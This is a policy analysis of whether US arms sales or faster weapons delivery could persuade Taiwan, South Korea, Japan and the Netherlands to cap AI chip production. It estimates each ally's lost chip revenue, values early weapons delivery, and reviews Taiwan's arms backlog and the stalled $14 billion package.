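# Arms sales and advanced weapons access as inducements for chip-producing allies to limit output

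## The proposed limit on chip output and how US arms sales work

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use by the thousand to train and run AI models. It has also ordered missiles, aircraft and other equipment worth tens of billions of dollars that the United States has not yet delivered. Some researchers who fear that AI is advancing too fast to control want governments to limit how many AI chips the world produces, and no such limit could work without Taiwan. This suggests a trade in which Taiwan would keep its AI chip output below an agreed level and the United States would speed up delivery of the missiles Taiwan has ordered.

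Washington could offer a version of the same trade to South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which supply other things that AI chips require and also buy American weapons. "Chip-producing allies" is a loose name for Taiwan and these three countries, since the United States has defence treaties with the three but not with Taiwan. The proposed limit is a chip output cap, meaning an agreed ceiling on how many advanced AI chips, or the parts and machines needed to make them, factories may produce in a given period.

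A cap on chip output is meant to slow the growth of computing power available for AI. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, cite forecasts that this power will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. The cap would apply at the factories, which are few and hard to hide.

Limiting chip output is not American policy. In September 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown of frontier AI because, he said, the country must stay ahead of China (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). The plan he rejected, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. None of these steps is a limit on chip production. Trading weapons for such a limit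 therefore assumes that the US government has come to want one.

### What a cap would restrict

A finished AI chip contains a logic chip, which does the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which feed it data. A process called advanced packaging joins the two closely enough for data to move quickly. The factory, or fab, prints the logic chip's circuits with lithography machines, the most advanced of which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

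Taiwan controls both the logic and the packaging through one company, TSMC. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90 percent. It adds that most AI chips come from a single generation of TSMC's manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants support. For packaging, there is no current alternative to TSMC at comparable scale or yield (the share of chips that come out working), according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

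South Korea's leverage comes from memory chips. Only three firms make HBM, and two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean; the third, Micron, is American. In the Netherlands, ASML makes all the world's EUV machines. Japan's leverage is spread across more products. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes it as the leader in ultra-pure materials and critical machinery, which in practice means light-sensitive coatings, blank masks and dozens of specialised tools. Much of this is also used to make ordinary chips, so a quota on Japanese materials would affect those too. Japan could more usefully agree to stop supplying any fab that exceeded its limit.

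A cap would also take effect faster in some countries than in others. Less packaging in Taiwan would mean fewer finished AI chips within months. Fewer new EUV machines from the Netherlands would reduce chip output only years later, because installed machines would keep running and the lost output would be from fabs that never opened. Scher and colleagues make a similar distinction, proposing tighter rules for selling chipmaking equipment than for selling chips because a chip is useful for a few years, while the equipment goes on making chips for many.

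Since every AI chip needs all of these parts, a firm limit on one scarce part limits the total. Taiwan could in theory cap most of the world's output alone, but buyers could turn to other chipmakers. The 2026 essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* places Samsung and the American firm Intel perhaps a few years behind TSMC, with China's SMIC further back. Orders that Taiwan turned away would speed their progress. TSMC is also building in Arizona, under American jurisdiction, where one of six planned fabs is operating, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Unless Washington capped those fabs too, it would be asking Taiwan to give up an industry that was already moving to the United States.

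Checking a cap looks easier than agreeing on one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 fabs necessary for AI chip production, while Barnett and colleagues refer to dozens of highly advanced fabs. Inspectors could cover either number. The same production lines also make smartphone processors, but a cap need not restrict those. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors could distinguish AI chips from smartphone processors because AI chips carry far more high-bandwidth memory and have circuits specialised for multiplying matrices.

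### The published proposals

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), the "Pause Button" paper, sets out the fullest scheme for a cap, using national production quotas. Governments would define a high-performance AI chip by computing density, memory bandwidth or score on a standard benchmark. The United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would then divide quotas among their own manufacturers, coordinating through a treaty or an alliance of chip producers, and could adjust the quotas as risks and demand changed. The scheme is modelled on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly production quotas for controlled drugs and on OPEC members' coordination of oil output. A chipmaker would need a licence to produce above a set threshold and would log each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors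 would compare with factory output. A chipmaker that exceeded its quota could be fined, lose its licence or lose access to lithography tools and design software.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates halting the development of superintelligence, treat a cap on chip output as a secondary measure. Their draft agreement mainly restricts how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Chip production would continue, with inspectors tracking each new chip from the fab to a declared data centre. Production would stop only at plants where such tracking was impossible or not yet in place. The agreement's Executive Council could also limit total yearly output to keep any country from stockpiling enough chips to leave the agreement and race ahead. The limit would still allow for replacing ageing chips and for "modest expansion for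 approved applications". A ban on all new AI chips appears only in the commentary, as a fallback if monitoring chips and preventing smuggling prove infeasible.

The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only by consensus, so Taiwan would be accepting a production ceiling that China had helped to set. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could adhere to the agreement without signing it, much as it already admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. This deals with Taiwan's legal status but not with the political problem of offering it missiles in return for limiting output. China objects to American arms sales to Taiwan and would hold a veto over the cap.

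Other authors would set the limit at zero. Barnett and colleagues outline a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in making new AI chips. A pause would be simpler to verify, because rival states would only need to confirm that fabs are not making cutting-edge chips, rather than count permitted chips or monitor how data centres use them. Barnett and colleagues think one country could impose the moratorium as a last resort, and that this possibility might push rivals to coordinate. Knaan Harpaz (2026), in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, would halt production of new AI processors for data-centre training clusters through export controls on EUV equipment and agreements on fabrication, and accepts that the economic cost would be trillions of dollars.

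Production caps remain a minority idea even among people who want binding international limits on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposed agreements and found caps in two, the Pause Button paper and the MIRI draft. In their own analysis, they follow the MIRI draft in assuming that production would halt at fabs that inspectors cannot track. They judge only whether such measures are technically feasible and set aside "legal, commercial, and sovereignty frictions", which are the obstacles an inducement would have to overcome.

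The proposals contain little detail about what the producing countries would get in return. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the US government paid farmers to grow less, and suggest a similar mix of incentives, licences and sanctions for chipmakers. They don't specify how much would be paid or who would pay it, and the money would go to companies even though governments would have to give the consent. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* also proposes government buyouts of the companies, and payments to people who hand in chips.

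Scher and colleagues do address governments, writing that participation could be encouraged with "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", and with economic sanctions where that was not enough. Another incentive they list is that members could make and own AI chips without provoking a response from other states. This is a weak offer for Taiwan or South Korea, which already make AI chips or their parts without needing anyone's permission. The offer of "security" is the closest any of these proposals comes to an arms deal. It might include weapons, but the draft does not mention them.

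No published plan appears to offer weapons in exchange for a cap on chip output, so the idea has to be judged on indirect evidence, such as what chip revenue is worth to each ally, how long its weapons take to arrive and what the United States has obtained through past arms sales. Washington would have to bargain with four governments, which is a manageable number. MIRI argues that an agreement can hold without worldwide adoption if its members control advanced chips, fabs and cloud access. Together, the United States and the chip-producing allies hold most of the advanced chips and fabs.

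### How an American arms sale proceeds

Most large sales of American weapons to these countries go through Foreign Military Sales (FMS), a system in which the foreign government buys from the US government, which contracts with the manufacturer.

A sale begins when the buyer sends a letter of request stating what it wants, often after asking for a rough price and delivery date. The Pentagon and the State Department then consider whether to sell it and whether to release the technology inside it. If the sale is large, the executive branch must send Congress a formal notification before it can offer the contract. The press reports these notifications as arms sales, but they give only an upper estimate of quantity and cost, and some of the sales shrink or never happen. The arms backlog, meaning weapons notified to Congress but not yet fully delivered, may therefore include items that have no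 contract.

The next step is the letter of offer and acceptance, the agreement between the two governments. It lists the items, the payment schedule, and estimates of the price and delivery date. The buyer signs and pays a deposit. Taiwan signs through its representative office in Washington because the United States does not formally recognise its government. Both estimates can change. The buyer owes the weapons' final cost plus an administrative fee, and has little recourse if they arrive late.

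The US Army, Navy or Air Force places a contract with the manufacturer only after this, often combining the foreign order with its own. Negotiating the contract can take a year or more. The weapons are then built, usually on a production line that serves the American forces and several foreign buyers. The delivery queue is the order in which they all receive their weapons. The foreign buyer also receives training and years of sustainment, which means the spare parts, software, munitions and maintenance that keep the weapons usable.

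The value of an American promise to deliver weapons faster depends on where in this sequence an order stands. Before the contract, the delay is mostly paperwork, and officials can shorten it by giving the case their attention. Once the order is in production, the limits are physical, and Taiwan can get missiles earlier only if another buyer gets them later, the manufacturer expands the production line, or American forces give up some of their own stock.

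In a direct commercial sale, the foreign government negotiates with the manufacturer, and the US government grants or refuses an export licence, notifying Congress of larger sales. The buyer has more freedom to negotiate price and terms. The US government has less to bargain with because it is not a party to the contract and does not set the delivery date. It also sells some sensitive weapons only through FMS.

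In both channels the buyer normally pays the full price. Grants and subsidised loans exist, and Taiwan has received some military aid, but the chip-producing allies mostly buy with their own money. An American offer of weapons is therefore usually an offer to sell them. The United States can make that offer more attractive by allowing the purchase of a restricted system (one it sells or shares with few countries or none), by moving the buyer up the delivery queue, or by lowering the price. Selling a restricted system puts military secrets at risk, faster delivery makes other customers or the American forces wait longer, and a discount needs public money.

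Any of these can be an inducement, a benefit offered in return for a change of policy. A threat is an announcement that the United States will withdraw something it has already promised. Goldstein and Salib (2026), for example, argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring Beijing to a mutual slowdown. An inducement can easily become a threat when an ally is waiting for weapons it has already ordered. Suppose a signed offer to Taiwan estimates that missiles will be delivered in 2030. Offering them in 2028 in exchange for a cap would be an inducement, while saying they would arrive in 2032 without a cap would be a threat. But the 2030 date is only an estimate and the United States manages the queue, so Taiwan could not be sure whether delivery in 2028 was a real improvement or whether officials had let the schedule slip in order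 to have something to offer.

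## Estimating what each ally would lose and what weapons are worth to it

A government deciding whether to accept a cap on chip output would compare the income it would lose with the value of the weapons it would get. Nobody publishes either figure. Most chip companies report their profits without saying how much comes from AI chips, and a weapon's price is a poor guide to what it is worth to the buyer. Any estimate therefore depends on assumptions, a few of which matter far more than the rest.

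### What the companies earn from AI

TSMC comes closest to reporting the right number. In its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company said that AI accelerators, its name for AI chips, made up a "high-teens percent" of its 2025 revenue of $122 billion, or about $22 billion. It forecast that this revenue would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, which implies about $35 billion in 2026. That estimate is probably too low, because TSMC has since raised its forecast for total revenue growth in 2026. In January it expected close to 30 percent, and by July, in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), it expected slightly more than 40 percent and described AI demand as "extremely robust".

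The upper limit is much higher because two-thirds of TSMC's revenue comes from what it calls high-performance computing, which includes processors for servers, laptops and networks as well as AI chips. *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports revenue of $46.7 billion and net profit of about $24 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and a revenue forecast of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion for the fourth. That puts the year's revenue at about $176 billion and the high-performance part at about $117 billion. A cap on AI chips would also reduce some sales of other chips in this category, since data centres with fewer AI chips need fewer of the ordinary processors that work beside them.

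The South Korean figures are larger and harder to interpret, because they combine high-bandwidth memory with ordinary memory, whose prices have also soared. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter, a margin of 80 percent (Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) reports that Samsung's chip division made 106.5 trillion won, nearly all of the company's profit, on revenue of 147.1 trillion.

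ASML earned €5 billion on sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). It expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for the full year (金融界, *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望*, 2026). Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking tools, forecasts an operating profit of 1.17 trillion yen ($7.41 billion) for its financial year, up 87 percent (Reuters, *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns*, 2026).

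Some of these companies matter far more to their national economies than others. SK Hynix and Samsung's chip division together made 190 trillion won in one quarter, equal to more than 25 percent of South Korea's average quarterly GDP in 2025. TSMC's operating profit for 2026, about $100 billion, is more than a tenth of Taiwan's yearly GDP. ASML's sales are around 4 percent of Dutch GDP, and Tokyo Electron's profit is less than 0.2 percent of Japan's. All of them sell mostly to foreign customers, so a lost sale is usually a lost export. Lost tax revenue is easiest to estimate for Taiwan. TSMC expects to pay 17 to 18 percent of its 2026 profit in tax, or roughly $18 billion, though a little of that goes to other governments.

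### The yearly loss under two caps

Suppose one cap holds output at its 2026 level and a stricter one cuts it to half that level. A company's loss in any later year is what it would have sold without the cap minus what the cap allows it to sell. If TSMC's AI revenue would otherwise have grown by 57 percent in 2027, from $35 billion to about $54 billion, the first cap would cost it nearly $20 billion in sales, or about $12 billion in profit at an operating margin of 60 percent.

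The other allies need more guesswork. For South Korea, assume that high-bandwidth memory makes up 15 percent of the two companies' chip revenue, that the third quarter's pace lasts a year, and that sales grow by 40 percent in 2027, the rate at which SK Hynix expects the market for AI data-centre infrastructure to expand. For ASML and Tokyo Electron, assume that half the business depends on AI and would grow by 30 percent, which is how much ASML plans to raise its capacity in 2027. Holding prices and profit margins steady gives these losses:

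| Ally | AI-related business in 2026 | Profit lost in 2027 under a freeze | Profit lost in 2027 if output is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan (TSMC) | $35 billion in sales | $12 billion | $22 billion |
| South Korea (SK Hynix and Samsung) | $114 billion in sales | $34 billion | $77 billion |
| Netherlands (ASML) | €22 billion in sales | €3 billion | €8 billion |
| Japan (Tokyo Electron) | $3.7 billion in profit | $1 billion | $3 billion |

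The South Korean row is the least certain. If high-bandwidth memory is only 5 percent of chip revenue, the losses fall to a third of those shown. The Japanese row leaves out the makers of coatings, blank masks and other tools, so Japan's true loss is larger.

A freeze takes away only growth, but the loss becomes large because growth compounds. On TSMC's forecast, its AI revenue would pass $130 billion in 2029. A freeze would cost it about $100 billion in sales that year, and halving output would cost about $116 billion. From 2027 to 2029, it would lose about $100 billion in profit under a freeze and $130 billion if output were halved. An ally that expects the AI boom to last would therefore resist a freeze almost as hard as a cut. One that shares investors' doubts about the returns on AI might see little to lose, because it would expect falling demand to hold output down anyway.

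Higher prices could offset much of this loss. When supply falls short, buyers bid up what remains, as they recently did in the memory market. The price of a standard memory chip doubled from $13 in March 2026 to $26 in September (권 2026, *삼성전자, 엔비디아도 넘은 '영업익 100조'...2028년에도 좋다*), and Samsung's profits broke records. To lose no profit in 2027, TSMC would have to charge about a third more per AI chip under a freeze and more than twice as much if output were halved. The increase under a freeze is much smaller than the one memory buyers have already paid. A freeze could thus work like an OPEC production quota, with the cost falling on the buyers, who are largely American cloud companies, and the chipmakers might need little persuading.

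The offset may be incomplete. TSMC describes its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic", meaning it prefers loyal customers to the highest price the market will bear. SK Hynix has signed long-term contracts, typically for five years, that keep prices within a fixed range and cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its memory output is effectively sold out to 2029. A cap would force it either to break some of these agreements or to cut its uncommitted sales, which are the ones that could fetch scarcity prices.

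Factories can also switch products. A line that stops making high-bandwidth memory can make ordinary memory, which is now very profitable, and TSMC could use some of its capacity for smartphone and server processors. But the extra supply would lower the prices of these chips, and much of the demand for ordinary memory also comes from AI data centres. Switching would help TSMC and the Korean companies most if the cap were mild and they had to redirect few wafers.

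ASML and Tokyo Electron are in a different position because customers buy new machines mainly to expand. A cap that freezes machine sales would leave ASML with this year's sales, but if the cap freezes chip output instead, AI chipmakers would need hardly any additional machines, and the half of ASML's business that depends on AI could mostly disappear. ASML would then lose about €12 billion in profit in 2027, rather than €3 billion under a cap on machines, and raising the price per machine would not help much with so few buyers. Replacement parts and maintenance would offset some of this loss, but the Dutch government would still want to know which kind of cap it was agreeing to before it discussed compensation.

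### Why a $10 billion sale is worth less than $10 billion

Taiwan pays for its own weapons, so its gain from a $10 billion sale is their value to Taiwan minus the $10 billion price. If the weapons are worth $12 billion to Taiwan, permission to buy them is worth $2 billion.

If Taiwan has already signed the contract, it expects to receive the weapons anyway, so Washington can only offer to deliver them sooner. The inducement is then worth as much as the extra time. The two ways to estimate that value give very different answers.

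The simpler method uses the equipment's service life. If Taiwan has ordered $10 billion of equipment that will last 20 years, and the benefit is the same each year and adds up to the price Taiwan paid, then each year of use is worth $500 million. Delivery two years early is therefore worth $1 billion.

Equipment that arrives two years early also wears out two years early, but this hardly changes the estimate. Taiwan gets the same 20 years of use but starts sooner, and a benefit now is worth more than the same benefit later. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, moving $10 billion of benefits forward by two years is worth about $930 million. That value would fall if Taiwan also had to pay two years earlier.

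The other method values the weapons by how much they reduce the expected losses from war. Missiles that sit in storage for 20 years are still valuable if they help prevent a war. Suppose a war would cost Taiwan $3 trillion, roughly three years of its GDP, and having the equipment lowers the chance of war by half a percentage point in each of the two extra years. The expected saving is 0.5 percent of $3 trillion, or $15 billion, each year and $30 billion in total.

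The first figure, $1 billion, would cover only about a month of the profit TSMC would lose under a freeze in 2027. Even bringing forward $30 billion of equipment, a large part of Taiwan's backlog, would be worth only a quarter of that year's loss. On the war-risk estimate, the original $10 billion order would be worth more than twice the 2027 loss, but less than a third of the total losses through 2029.

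The disagreement is mainly over how much early delivery lowers the yearly chance of war, assumed here to be half a percentage point. The cost of a war matters too, but reasonable guesses about it probably differ by a factor of three or four, while guesses about how much a batch of missiles changes Beijing's decision could differ by a factor of a hundred. If the reduction is 0.05 points a year, early delivery is worth $3 billion. To cover TSMC's losses under a freeze to 2029, the reduction would have to be about 1.7 points a year. If the yearly chance of war is only 2 percent, one $10 billion order would have to almost eliminate it.

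Half a point is a generous assumption. If $10 billion of equipment were worth $15 billion a year to Taiwan, it would be worth $300 billion over its life, 30 times its price, and Taiwan ought to be spending far more on defence than it does. Its lower spending doesn't prove the assumption wrong, since the United States rations the weapons and voters may underestimate a danger they have lived with for decades. The risk may also be concentrated in a few years, in which case weapons that arrive before then are worth much more than they would be if the risk were spread evenly. But a large delivery could also provoke Beijing to act before the weapons arrived, if it saw that they were about to end its chances of success.

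The war-risk method suits Taiwan best. The service-life figure is more accurate for the Netherlands, because it shares its defence with the rest of NATO and one Dutch order changes the odds of a war very little. South Korea faces a real threat, but it has a large arsenal, its own arms industry and an American treaty commitment. Even if a war would cost $3 trillion, weapons would have to lower the risk by more than one percentage point to offset one year of South Korea's losses under a freeze. Japan is the most promising case, because Tokyo Electron's loss of about $1 billion in 2027 is no more than the service-life value of getting $10 billion of weapons two years early, even without any assumptions about war.

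### Who bears the loss and who receives the weapons

A cap on chip output would take profit from chip companies and their shareholders, while the weapons would go to the armed forces and would not replace the profits TSMC uses to pay dividends. Adding up a country's gains and losses hides this difference.

A finance ministry would also lose less than the company. If TSMC loses $12 billion in profit and its tax rate is 17 to 18 percent, the government directly loses about $2 billion in tax. The rest falls on shareholders, and foreign investors own most of TSMC. Taiwan's government may not care much about foreign investors' losses, which would bring the compensation it requires closer to what early delivery of weapons could be worth to it.

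That reasoning has limits, because domestic shareholders vote. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to its shareholders for 2026, as Nam reports, and South Korea's national pension fund is a large investor in SK Hynix and Samsung. Workers and suppliers would lose as well. TSMC is building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and has budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion for investment worldwide in 2026. A freeze announced before a fab is built would save the company the construction cost, but the towns and contractors that expected the work would get nothing.

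Some businesses would gain from a cap. Samsung's phone, television and appliance division has been losing money partly because memory is so expensive, according to 권. Its costs would fall if a cap pushed production back to ordinary memory. But these gains would be spread thinly over many manufacturers and their customers, who are unlikely to lobby for a cap as hard as the chipmakers would lobby against it.

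A government that accepted the trade would therefore probably have to compensate domestic suppliers and workers. If scarcity raised chip prices, it could fund the compensation by auctioning production quotas, but chipmakers would object because the auction would take away the higher profits that made the cap tolerable. It could also use general taxation, but Taiwan buys its American weapons from the same budget, and a cap would reduce the tax receipts that pay for both.

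If the United States took $2 billion off the price of missiles that Taiwan has already budgeted for, Taiwan could spend that $2 billion on compensation. A $2 billion cash payment would have the same effect. Weapons are more useful than cash in this bargain only when the United States offers something Taiwan could not otherwise buy, such as an earlier place in the delivery queue or a system that the United States refuses to sell.

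### Whether the chip industry itself protects Taiwan

The discussion so far treats chips as income, but many people in Taiwan also see them as a defence. The "silicon shield" is the idea that the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips deters a Chinese attack, both because China would suffer from losing them and because the United States would fight to keep them. The Stimson Center argues that Taiwan's unmatched chip industry gives the United States a strong interest in the island's security, and that closer cooperation on AI could strengthen it. On the silicon shield view, Taiwan would be weakening one defence to gain another if it accepted a cap in return for weapons.

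Even without a cap on output, American pressure to move production has reduced Taiwanese people's trust in the United States and raised doubts about the silicon shield, according to the Stimson Center. The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40 percent of US demand for advanced chips by the end of its term, and the January 2026 trade agreement commits Taiwanese companies to investing $250 billion in the United States. In July, TSMC added $100 billion to its investment in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion.

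There are good reasons to doubt that the shield works at all. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC, and its leaders might accept a severe economic loss for what they regard as national unification. American export controls already deny China many of the most advanced AI chips, so China has less to lose if the fabs stop. A war that destroyed the fabs might even hurt the United States more than China. American dependence on the chips could be a reason to defend Taiwan, but it could also make a president hesitate to start a fight that would probably wreck the fabs.

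The argument for the silicon shield is that it is useful if it makes Beijing less sure that Washington would stay out of a war, even if it could not stop a determined attack. An economic shock large enough to hit every American technology company would make staying out harder, whatever the president thinks of Taiwan itself. This deterrent effect is impossible to measure, as is that of the missiles.

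Even if the shield is real, a cap need not weaken it. The shield works because buyers can't easily go elsewhere, which depends more on Taiwan's share of production than on how many chips it makes. If every producer cut output by the same proportion, Taiwan's share would stay the same and chips would be scarcer. A limit on Taiwan alone would weaken the shield, because orders would move to Samsung and to plants in Arizona, and Taiwan's share would fall.

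A harder problem is that the United States would be asking for a cap because it had decided that the world was making too many AI chips, so it would have less reason to fear losing the factories that make them. It would still need Taiwan's other chips, but Taiwanese leaders would notice that AI had become a much weaker reason to link American security to Taiwan's.

The added risk of war can be included in the earlier sum. Suppose the cap makes Taiwan matter less to Washington, and this raises the chance of war by only a tenth of a percentage point a year. If a war would cost $3 trillion, the expected loss is $3 billion a year for as long as the cap lasts. Early delivery of weapons helps for two years. Even if that is worth $30 billion, which is a generous estimate, ten years of added risk would cancel it out, before counting lost chip income.

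## Delivering Taiwan's weapons faster

Earlier delivery is only worth offering if the United States can achieve it. Taiwan looks like the best place to try, since it has the most to fear from a war and a long list of American weapons on order. The Taiwan Security Monitor's *Arms Sales Backlog* (2026), a tally by a research project at George Mason University, counts 28 open sales worth $29.72 billion as of 30 September 2026. About $12.9 billion of this is for traditional weapons such as fighter jets and howitzers, which are powerful but expensive and require more training. Another $14.5 billion is for asymmetric weapons, such as drones and truck-mounted missiles, which are mobile, fairly cheap and meant to counter China's advantages without copying its forces. The other $2.3 billion is for munitions.

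A month later, *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, October 2026 Update* (O’Connor, Brown and Bell, 2026) put the total at $30.16 billion. The total rose because the researchers restored two sales of Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, worth $440 million, not because Taiwan had bought more weapons. They had earlier removed the sales in the mistaken belief that the missiles had arrived.

### What Taiwan is waiting for

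The United States owes Taiwan less than these totals suggest. A sale counts at its full value until the last item arrives, so the F-16 sale still adds $8 billion even though the first jets have arrived. The total did not change as Taiwan received the first 80 of its 108 Abrams tanks, then fell by $2 billion when the last 28 arrived in April 2026.

The values are also ceilings, because they come from the notifications to Congress. The administration notified Congress of a $4.03 billion howitzer sale, and Taiwan's contract is worth $2.35 billion. For rocket launchers, the notified value was $4.05 billion and the contract is worth $3.92 billion. For a large order of drones, the notified value was $1.1 billion and the contract is worth about $880 million. Together, the three contracts are 22 percent below the notified values, though later contracts for parts and support may narrow the gap. On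 the other hand, the tally leaves out maintenance, spare parts and training.

More than a third of the backlog is too new to be overdue. *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, November 2025 Update* (O'Connor and Gomez, 2025) put the backlog at $21.54 billion that November. The next month the Trump administration notified Congress of a package worth about $11.1 billion, and six of its sales make up $10.9 billion of the current total. Taiwan's defence ministry describes only three purchases as delayed: the F-16s, Mark 48 torpedoes and an air-to-ground weapon called JSOW. Together they are worth about $8.6 billion. The ministry says 21 other sales are on schedule, a count that O'Connor and colleagues consider conservative.

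| Sale | Notified to Congress | Notified value | Arrived so far | Latest expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 fighters | August 2019 | $8 billion | 5 of 66 jets | No firm date |
| Harpoon coastal missiles | October 2020 | $2.37 billion | At least 5 launchers and 1 radar truck | Mid-2028 |
| HIMARS rocket launchers (latest order) | December 2025 | $4.05 billion | None | December 2032 |
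| Paladin howitzers | December 2025 | $4.03 billion | None | December 2034 |
| ALTIUS drones (second order) | December 2025 | $1.1 billion | None | 2033 |
| Mark 48 torpedoes | June 2017 and May 2020 | $430 million | None | 2030 |

The F-16s are late mainly because of problems at the manufacturers. Lockheed Martin's finance chief told shareholders in April 2026 that the jets had run into "issues during the flight test". The first batch was also due to come without its built-in electronic warfare system, because its maker, L3Harris, is behind on production. Two jets left South Carolina in August, turned back to Hawaii in early September, and reached Taiwan on 2 October, eight days after Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington. O'Connor and colleagues attribute the last delay to weather and maintenance, although the timing looks suspicious. Three more jets followed in November,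 according to ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026). A president could have done little to speed this up, because moving Taiwan up the delivery queue does not help while the jet is still in testing.

Taiwan's Harpoon order covers 100 launchers, 25 radar trucks and 400 missiles for attacking ships from the shore. The ministry expects the first 100 missiles by the end of 2026, more than six years after the notification. Saudi Arabia is waiting for the same system, and in March 2026 the head of the Pentagon agency that runs FMS confirmed that Taiwan has priority. Washington has already given Taiwan this priority without asking for anything on chips, and the missiles are still slow to arrive.

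American aid to Ukraine explains less of Taiwan's arms backlog than critics of the aid suppose. *The Real Reasons for Taiwan's Arms Backlog*, published in War on the Rocks, found that only about a third of the $21 billion in weapons Taiwan had bought since 2015 were of types Ukraine also needed. It attributed most of the delay to the limits of American industry.

Taiwan can cause delays too, as its orders for HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, show. It has two open orders. The older one, notified in December 2022, is for 18 launchers, which the ministry expected before the last quarter of 2026. The much larger one, notified in December 2025, nearly lapsed in March 2026 because the American offer was about to expire before Taiwan's legislature had agreed on a budget. Lawmakers let the ministry sign anyway, and American officials extended the deadline for the first payment. Production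 is now the main limit, since American forces have been firing the same rockets in the war with Iran. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs Taiwan's Institute for National Policy Research, told ABC News, "They just can't produce so many of these missiles in a short period."

Drones have arrived fastest. A first order of ALTIUS drones, worth $300 million, took 21 months from notification to full delivery, while KVIA put the figure for the tanks at 81 months. But the Taiwanese newspaper *Liberty Times* reported that one batch came without chargers, because some charger components were made in China, and that American technicians had to travel to Taiwan to service the drones. Several Switchblades, another American drone, crashed in training in August after losing their signal. An offer of faster delivery would also have to cover maintenance and support, or Taiwan could get its weapons early and be unable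 to use them.

### The stalled $14 billion package

Taiwan also wants a package of missiles, anti-drone weapons and air-defence systems worth about $14 billion. It is not in the backlog because Congress has only cleared it informally, in January 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* (2026) reports that the White House had not sent the formal notification by 9 November, and counts the delay as the fourth major disruption in arms sales to Taiwan in 21 years.

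Trump was fairly open about the reason after visiting Xi in Beijing in May, when he called the package a "very good negotiating chip" with China. Other officials have pointed to the war with Iran, though not consistently. The acting navy secretary, Hung Cao, told senators on 21 May that the pause was pending further talks with Beijing, including on the Middle East. Eight days later the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the pause had nothing to do with munitions stocks. In September the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the government was weighing Taiwan's order against stockpiles and production capacity.

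The shortage is real, but it is a weak reason to withhold a notification, which takes no missiles from American stocks. The administration has also kept notifying Congress of sales to other countries, including 2,020 Javelin anti-tank missiles for Egypt and 500 Patriot interceptors for Ukraine in October. Taiwan has both types on order. If scarcity were the main reason for the hold, these sales should have waited too, unless the administration considers the other buyers' needs more urgent than Taiwan's.

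Critics think the hold does more harm than delaying the weapons. Doshi argues in *Trump Shouldn’t Give China a Veto on Taiwan Arms Sales* that it will embolden China and weaken deterrence. The German Marshall Fund adds that Beijing sees the hold as proof that it has a say over American arms sales, and that the longer Beijing has to get used to the hold, the angrier it will be when Washington lifts it. If that is right, each month of delay makes the consequences of releasing the package worse for the United States, without making the weapons any more useful to Taiwan.

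Taiwan's government has had little official information. In May it said Washington had not told it of any delay (Blanchard and Lee, 2026, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales*). Trump said he would speak to Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, before deciding, then changed his mind. In August the senior Republican Michael McCaul said Trump would soon send the package to Congress (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress*), but no notification followed.

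Trump's later meetings with Xi have given him reasons to keep delaying the package. Before their summit in Washington on 24 September, the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that Beijing had threatened to cancel it if the United States approved new arms for Taiwan. Reuters reported that Xi would also ask for a pause in deliveries already under way. Neither government mentioned arms sales in its statement afterwards. Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, said that existing sales were unchanged, while the package stayed on hold (ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026)).

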